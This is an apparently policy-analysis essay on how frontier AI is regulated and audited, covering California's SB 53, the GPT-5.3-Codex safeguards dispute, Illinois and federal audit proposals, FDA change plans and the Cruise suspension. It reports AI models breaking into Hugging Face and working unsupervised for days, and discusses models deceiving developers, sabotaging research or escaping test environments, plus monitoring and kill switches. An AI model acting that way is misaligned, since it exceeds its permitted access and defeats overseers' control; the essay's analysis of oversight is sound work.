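The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel can warn the Commission about a dangerous model, and a warning may lead to an evaluation.

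Experts on frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. When the Commission appoints evaluators, it must consider any owners or staff they share with developers, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission might have very few people to choose from. It could widen the choice by paying for enough evaluations each year that a good testing organisation could survive without contracts from developers.

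## How American states judge a frontier developer

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but gives no state authority a role like the AI Office's in reviewing the limits developers set. The Attorney General can sue a developer that violates its framework, and the court would then have to interpret a document the developer wrote.

### Holding a company to its own promises

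AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. They include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law doesn't specify what that approach should be.

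Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for cyber risks, and the company releases a model that only its own staff have tested. The Attorney General would have to:

1. identify the version of the framework that applied at the time;
2. interpret the promise, including whether an upgraded model counts as "new";
3. prove what the company did;
4. persuade the court that the breach was severe enough to deserve the penalty he wants.

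He wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that outside testing works, so the case would be much simpler than one about "adequate" safeguards. But if the framework promised outside tests only "where useful", he might have no case.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so ten releases without a promised test could count as one violation or ten. For a company with annual revenue just over $500 million, the smallest that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The EU can fine a company of that size up to 3%.

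SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers a developer's claims about following its framework, but not the duty to follow it. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore avoid a penalty for claiming it had complied, but still face one for failing to comply.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a framework under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as having "High" cyber capability. The company's framework requires some models at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

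The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about when the framework requires these safeguards. The Midas Project believed that High cyber capability was enough. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that the framework was "ambiguous" and could give that impression. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions of the framework.

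OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI's interpretation makes sense given the purpose of the safeguards. A model that can break into computers but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to succeed at sabotage. But the company disclosed this interpretation only when it released the model. If a developer could rely on an undisclosed intention, outsiders could never be sure what the developer had promised. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge could treat a framework similarly. SB 53 doesn't expressly require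 this, but it does require courts to read the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, somebody still has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgment that the model had not shown it, but acknowledged having no robust tests or threshold for this ability. Its report described "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks on computer networks, where the model completed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor. American government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

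None of this proves that the model passed a threshold that OpenAI had not defined. But the company treated similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. Because of the second assumption, it did not have to apply the disputed safeguards. A framework could prevent this inconsistency by specifying what the company must assume when its tests are inconclusive.

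OpenAI did check its staff's use of the model, but only afterwards. The company acknowledged that such checks can't prevent harm in the way a full set of safeguards for internal use would need to.

### The same framework in July

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which raised the question of autonomy again. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reports that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had the autonomy OpenAI had found missing in February, and asked where the safeguards were.

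The incident also raised a dispute about "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework. The framework commits the company to stop developing a model at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to have reached that level. But one definition of it covers models that can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been serious enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report.

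Under SB 53, the meaning of "all severity levels" could determine whether a company can legally keep developing a model, although Nolan describes the framework as a voluntary commitment.

### Why a developer might write loosely

SB 53 exposes a company to more legal risk when its framework is more specific, because each specific promise gives the Attorney General something to enforce. For example, two companies might have the same safeguards, but one promises to monitor every internal session in real time while the other promises "monitoring appropriate to the risk". If both monitoring systems fail for a week, the first company has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that it hasn't.

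Several things work against this incentive:

- **European requirements.** If a signatory of the EU's code uses one framework for both markets, California gets the benefit of the measurable risk levels that the code requires. The company could still write a separate and vaguer document for California.
- **Public comparison.** Watchdogs, journalists and customers can see which companies avoid commitments. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a watchdog noticed a possible breach by comparing two public documents.
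- **Employees.** SB 53 protects safety staff who report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation. An employee may know that the company has a strict internal rule behind a vague public sentence.
- **Reasons for changes.** A developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. This makes it embarrassing to weaken a commitment, but nobody has to approve the change.

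The 30-day window also apparently lets a company relax a commitment, release a model under the new terms and publish the change four weeks later. Requiring companies to publish changes before they take effect, except for urgent security fixes, would prevent this and add little burden.

European requirements are probably the strongest of these pressures, because only they require a company to be specific. Johnston called SB 53's minimum low because a company can choose and change its own plan, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it.

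### Suing under older laws

SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact, so California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can act under those laws instead. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

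Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. He also relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Those profits could far exceed $1 million.

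The nuisance claim weakens the incentive to write a loose framework, since a court would look at what OpenAI did and the danger it created. The deception claim may strengthen that incentive, because Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, and a specific promise is easier to prove false than a vague one.

A court hearing the nuisance claim would have to decide for itself which precautions a developer should have taken. OpenAI could object that it had no fair warning of that standard. It has already replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That defence is relevant if the question is whether OpenAI did worse than its competitors, but it is weaker if the whole industry was careless. Bonta says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. A court can investigate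 the facts on which that claim depends, such as who knew about the flaws and when.

Judging such evidence takes technical staff. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Bonta said in February he was "beefing up" his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme. Getting the evidence may be difficult too. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI in the lawsuit of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and published detailed technical and independent reports.

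States with no law on frontier models can still use their consumer protection and data privacy laws. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a letter in which a group of attorneys general claimed that OpenAI might have violated such laws. A developer could then face several courts, each with its own view of which precautions are reasonable.

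### What an Illinois auditor would check

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois's SB 315, which the state's legislature passed in May 2026, includes one. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compares the two states and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and that the governor had indicated he would sign it.

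SB 315 largely copies SB 53, so each developer still writes its own framework. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job and must report on:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law;
- any material departures from it, with the reasons for them;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry them out;
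- the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

The audit criteria come partly from the law and partly from the developer's framework. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these cover how to conduct an audit, not how much cyber risk is too much. If a framework allows a model to succeed in up to eight out of ten simulated break-ins, the auditor can confirm that the model succeeded in seven and that the company therefore stayed within its limit. Under this bill, the auditor's task doesn't include deciding whether eight was a sensible limit.

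An annual audit would still have helped with the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The auditor would have had to interpret the disputed sentence, examine the evidence on autonomy and explain any material departure. The Attorney General could have read the full report, and the public would have seen a summary. An auditor who tested the framework's wording before a release could also have found the ambiguity while it was easy to fix.

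The phrase "substantially complied" leaves the auditor considerable discretion. A company might keep 49 of its 50 commitments and break the one that prevents a dangerous model from reaching the internet. Whether the auditor finds substantial compliance would then depend on whether they count the commitments or weigh them by the harm they prevent. The duty to describe material departures reduces the problem, because readers can use the descriptions to judge the overall verdict for themselves.

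New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so large developers will soon have to follow another state's law as well.

### How SB 813 lost its standards

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March its sponsors replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces summaries of the bill's versions, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) dates the amendments.

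| Version | Who would set the criteria | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private bodies that the Attorney General designates, within minimum rules he sets | Certification is a defence to liability |
| May 2025 | The same bodies | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, unless the evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | Private verifiers that a new state commission designates, each with its own plan for reducing risk | None stated |
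| June 2026 | The state commission, which writes standards for auditors to apply | None stated |
| September 2026 (final) | Private verifiers that a state agency designates, with methods they propose themselves | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a factory's cooling system and injures a worker, who sues the developer. Under the March 2025 version, the developer could defeat the claim by showing that its system was certified. Under the May version, the worker could still win by proving that the developer had been careless. Under the final law, the court treats an audit as one piece of evidence. The developer might cite the audit to show that it took care, and the worker might point out that the auditor never tested the agent with industrial equipment.

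The final rule gives developers less reason to look for a lenient verifier, because a superficial audit may not persuade a court. It also gives them less reason to pay for any audit, because the law doesn't require one and an unfavourable report could help someone suing the developer.

The June version came closest to filling the gap in SB 53. Its commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" for meeting state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond it. But the advanced standard was supposed to test whether a system's risk was "appropriate" to its purpose, uses and potential harms, so the legislature would have given the commission the same vague word that the EU gave its standards bodies.

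In August, legislators removed the commission and both standards. They also narrowed the law to cover audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, and no longer audits of whether the AI itself meets minimum requirements for safety and reliability.

The state will judge the verifiers, officially called independent verification organisations, but not the systems they assess. A verifier must disclose the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, have competent staff and manage conflicts of interest. A developer may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Two designated verifiers could meet all these conditions and still use different pass marks for the same model.

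### Registering the auditors

Under a companion law, AB 1405, nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state, according to Mondaq. Auditors can't assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company during the previous 12 months. They must state in each report the audit's limitations and any steps needed to correct deficiencies, and keep their reports for at least ten years.

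Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026, and nine days later issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The requirements for designated verifiers are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. Mondaq's article is inconsistent about the date for the register, giving 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another.

The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four possible changes:

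- placing verifiers inside frontier companies;
- having verifiers check safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the duty to report incidents so that it covers loss of control.

In California, checks on risk assessments could go further than Illinois's compliance audits if the verifier may also judge whether the company's limits are sensible. California would still have to decide what happens when the verifier and the company disagree.

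SB 53's reporting duty is narrow. It covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts too, but a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore escape its test environment and break into another company's systems without clearly triggering the duty to report. A rule that covered any unauthorised access to an outside system would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to estimate how close the incident came to a catastrophe.

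### Whether California should credential auditors now

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to SB 813's author on 25 August, the day after he removed the commission. It welcomed the change but still opposed the bill. It argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside checks, and only then designate organisations to carry them out. It also objected that applicants need no minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent proof that their methods work.

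The Alliance's most specific criticism is of the lawsuit clause, which covers audits that follow a standard "identified under this chapter". The law doesn't explain who identifies a standard or how, so a court might have to decide whether a standard that a working group merely discussed qualifies. The Alliance also feared that companies would feel compelled to buy audits for protection in court, and wanted the law to state that the absence of an audit can't by itself prove fault.

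Other trade groups had opposed the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could have enough expertise to oversee standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It also warned that companies might have to treat the commission's standards as binding even if the commission had skipped the usual rulemaking procedures. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut could lead to conflicting rules.

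The bill's supporters answered that nobody had reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the idea of a permanent body that could update technical standards, because requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, wanted independent experts to write standards that could change with the technology. These arguments supported the June version much better than the final law, which contains no such body.

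Each of the industry's objections is reasonable, but together they could postpone outside checks indefinitely. The Chamber, TechNet and other groups had said in an earlier letter that auditors needed professional standards and accountability, and that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". The Alliance then called it premature to credential auditors while no general audit requirement existed. If the state waits for competent auditors before requiring audits, and auditors wait for a requirement before investing in staff, neither will act soon. California's approach of credentialing auditors first is a sensible way to avoid this deadlock, provided the state makes them prove their competence, for example by finding faults planted in test systems.

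### Who would set the criteria nationally

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which has no legal force. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write guidelines and voluntary standards, and would license verifiers. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The Center would read the results and could refer problems to the U.S. Attorney General.

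The federal verifier would check more than its counterpart in Illinois. It would assess the "adequacy" of the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards as well as compliance with the law, so it could object to a limit of eight break-ins even if the company had kept to it. But it would need a criterion for "adequate". If the Center's voluntary standards supplied one, they could become the usual test, much as optional guidance does. Otherwise each verifier would have to choose its own.

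Anthropic has proposed a similar role for outside evaluators, who would see the unredacted risk report and say publicly whether they disagreed with its main claims. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay that June, calling for a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. The developer would then bear the burden of uncertainty before release, but the authorities would still have to decide what the standards are.

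The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so it creates no new legal duty that courts would have to interpret. A company could still make its commitments under the accord enforceable in California by copying them into its safety framework.

SB 53 can also make federal guidance binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules. If it does, failing to comply with the document violates California law, even if the document is only guidance under federal law.

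## Deciding again after the system or the knowledge changes

A finding of compliance covers one version of a system, used in certain ways and judged on what people knew at the time, so it can become wrong even if nobody made a mistake. For example, a frontier developer audited in January may have replaced all the models the auditor examined by June.

### What should reopen a decision

| What changes | Who is best placed to notice | What to reopen |
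|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the system | The developer | Every test result that the update could affect |
| People use the system differently | The developer and its business customers, from usage records | Whether the original evidence covers the new users and tasks |
| An incident occurs | The developer, the victims or another authority | The part of the safety argument that failed, and other systems that rely on it |
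| Better safeguards become normal | The regulator, which can compare developers | Whether the old safeguards are still adequate |

The developer is usually the first to notice a change, but it often has the least reason to want a new decision. The AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. According to Buscemi and colleagues, draft Commission guidance proposes a common template for the incident reports. That would make it easier to spot when several companies report the same fault.

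A system can also get worse without an update. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an unchanged model gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions change.

Better safeguards may become normal while the system and its risks stay the same. For example, a developer may have reasonably refused to install a monitoring system because it cost far more than the harm it would prevent. If the price falls sharply, the refusal may no longer be reasonable, but the developer has little incentive to say so.

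Reopening decisions too readily also does harm. Under current EU rules, an update to a medical AI device may trigger a new conformity assessment. *The proposed reform* reports that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes, so patients may be left with an outdated one.

### Permission for changes in advance

American law deals with this by letting a manufacturer get permission for an update before making it. Under a section that Congress added to the U.S. Code in December 2022, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has approved. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan for AI devices, and the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same structure:

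1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically and whether every device will get the same one. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and inform users. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model.
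3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If an update later misses its pass mark, the manufacturer should record the failure and drop the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A regulator should look closely at repeated tests, because a poor update may eventually pass by luck.

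One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that watches intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original software catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most three percentage points. The update must then achieve two things:

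- a statistically significant fall in false alarms;
- a 95% confidence interval for the share of emergencies caught that stays above 87%.

Suppose the retrained software catches 893 of 1,000 emergencies, or 89.3%. If we treat the original 90% as exact, the confidence interval starts at about 87.2%, so the update passes provided false alarms have also fallen. If the manufacturer had found the same rate in only 300 emergencies, the interval would have started at about 85% and the update would have failed. The manufacturer therefore has a good reason to run a large enough test.

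The plan measures any loss in performance from the original software, so every update must stay above the same 87%. This prevents the kind of gradual drift that could affect retinal devices. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the one before it.

The statute also limits drift between competing devices. A competitor that seeks clearance by comparing its device to an existing one must use the version the FDA reviewed as its predicate. It can't use a version the manufacturer later changed under its plan until the FDA has cleared that version in a new submission.

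The FDA's other examples show where a plan stops:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with a limited loss of sensitivity | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
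| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well, even with equal accuracy |

A change can fall outside the plan even if it improves the software. In the FDA's example, retraining unexpectedly enables the intensive-care software to predict instability, but the FDA has never reviewed a method for testing that ability.

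Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. The protocol compared results for subgroups of patients with those of the previous version, so results for a small group could still get slightly worse with each update.

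These plans would suit some changes to frontier models better than others, because they cover only what a manufacturer can foresee when applying. Training can produce abilities that nobody planned, and developers often replace a model entirely. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that an FDA plan isn't blanket permission for new uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

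### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment whenever a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception for changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in its technical documentation.

This resembles the FDA's approach, but the AI Act doesn't specify how detailed the provider's description must be. One provider might write "retraining on new hospital data, with sensitivity above 87%", and another "periodic improvements in performance". The FDA would probably reject the second as too vague. Under the Act, most makers of hiring software will assess their own systems, so they will also approve their own lists of future changes. An authority could object, but probably only after the company had made the change.

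EU medical device law has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification", so medical manufacturers may have to judge the same update under two different tests. The proposed reform would add change control plans to the device law, which could bring the two tests closer.

AI agents can change without anyone updating them. For example, an agent that remembers past tasks may handle invoices differently after a month. Nannini and colleagues say that anticipated adaptation is particularly hard to separate from substantial modification in agents, and found that the AI Office had published no guidance on such changes by early 2026. A provider could define the boundary by behaviour, for instance by running the same tests every month and treating a large enough shift in the results as a modification.

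For the most capable general-purpose models, the conditions that would undermine a developer's model report can trigger a new decision, but the developer is usually the first to judge whether one of them has occurred. The AI Office could ask for conditions that outsiders can observe, such as the publication of a working attack on the model's safeguards.

### How California suspended Cruise

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

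California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling further driverless testing an "unreasonable risk to the public" (California DMV, 2023). The suspension order included no crash rate, comparison with human drivers or other measure of when a risk becomes unreasonable.

The DMV inferred from one crash that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. The car had been operating under Cruise's permit for public service, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's test vehicles might have the same fault. That is sensible if the cars run the same software. One crash can't show how often such a situation arises, but the DMV didn't need to know that to act. A count of collisions caused by Cruise's vehicles might have missed the problem, since a human driver caused this one.

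The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding information. According to the order, the video Cruise showed officials on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reports that Cruise disputed the accusation and said it had shared the full video.

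The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresentation of safety information as one of four legal grounds for the suspension. Misrepresentation is easier to prove than breach of a vague obligation, as with the EU's fines for misleading answers. Cruise's alleged omission also strengthened the argument that its cars were unsafe, because the DMV relied on the company's evidence to judge their safety.

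The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, and asking for a hearing wouldn't lift the suspension in the meantime. But the DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so the company could continue working on the fault.

### Withdrawing a model that people already use

A regulator with similar powers could suspend a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer could switch it off quickly, but hospitals and businesses may depend on it by then. Requiring a person to approve each action an AI agent drafts would be a closer equivalent of the safety driver. The regulator could also order a return to an earlier version, if that version doesn't have the same fault. The FDA already asks device makers to consider how they would reverse an update, and a frontier developer could test its method for doing so before release.

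Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. An authority could order the developer and download sites to stop offering the files, which would slow their spread. But it couldn't reliably delete existing copies or make users install a new safeguard. After an incident, it could do more by warning likely targets and helping them fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

The decision to release an open-weight model therefore has to allow for what people may do with it later. The assessor should judge the model after removing any safeguards that users could remove themselves, and leave a margin for improvements through further training. The developer could first offer the model only on its own servers, then publish the weights if a period of monitoring revealed no serious problem. But researchers and small companies that need their own copies would have to wait.

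### Models change faster than standards

| What happened | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The California DMV suspended Cruise after the crash | 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 22 days |
| OpenAI went from treating one model as "High" in cyber capability to classing another as "Critical" | February 2026 | September 2026 | 7 months |
| SWE-bench Verified went from release to rejection by OpenAI | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
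| The first European AI standard went from request to legal effect | 2023 | October 2026 | About 3 years |
| The FDA's change control plans for AI went from discussion paper to final guidance | April 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years and 8 months |

The DMV could act within weeks because it could already suspend a permit without first writing a general standard. Agreeing on criteria for everyone takes much longer. If a European committee had chosen SWE-bench Verified as its test of coding ability in 2024 and taken three years to finish the standard, it would have come out after OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark. The delay matters less for the standard the EU actually finished, which covers quality management, because those procedures go out of date more slowly than test questions.

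### What faster decisions cost

Regulators could adapt the FDA's plans to frontier models. For example, the AI Office could agree in advance that a developer may retrain a model to refuse fewer legitimate requests, as long as the retrained model completes no more than 20 of 100 simulated break-ins. New tools, longer unsupervised work or publication of the weights would still require a new assessment. Officials would spend time reviewing changes the developer might never make, and they would have to keep replacing the test questions.

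Evaluators who work inside a company all year could start testing before a release and would already know the system. But they might come to depend on good relations with the staff whose work they assess, as Boeing's delegated employees did. Paying them from an independent fund and moving them between companies would reduce that dependence, but some knowledge of the system would be lost with each move.

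A rule that reopens a decision after an incident requires little work until something goes wrong. But it gives a company a reason to avoid looking for incidents or to describe them as minor. The DMV learned about the Cruise car's second movement from another agency, so an AI regulator should also seek reports from victims, customers and employees. The rule should cover near misses too, because a review triggered only by serious harm can't protect the first victims.

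An expiry date requires a new review even if nobody notices a change. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last four years, which would be far too long for a frontier model. A much shorter period would create a lot of work. If 15 developers each offered three models and every finding lasted six months, the AI Office would have to do 90 reviews a year. At ten person-weeks each, the reviews would occupy about 20 people full-time, more than half of its AI safety team.

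If the reviewers fell behind, as notified bodies did with medical devices, the AI Office would have to take acceptable models off the market or extend their approvals without reviewing them. A simpler renewal could start with a declaration of everything that has changed, and outside evaluators could repeat some of the original tests. The AI Office would then need a full review only if the declaration or the new results gave it a reason to doubt the old finding.
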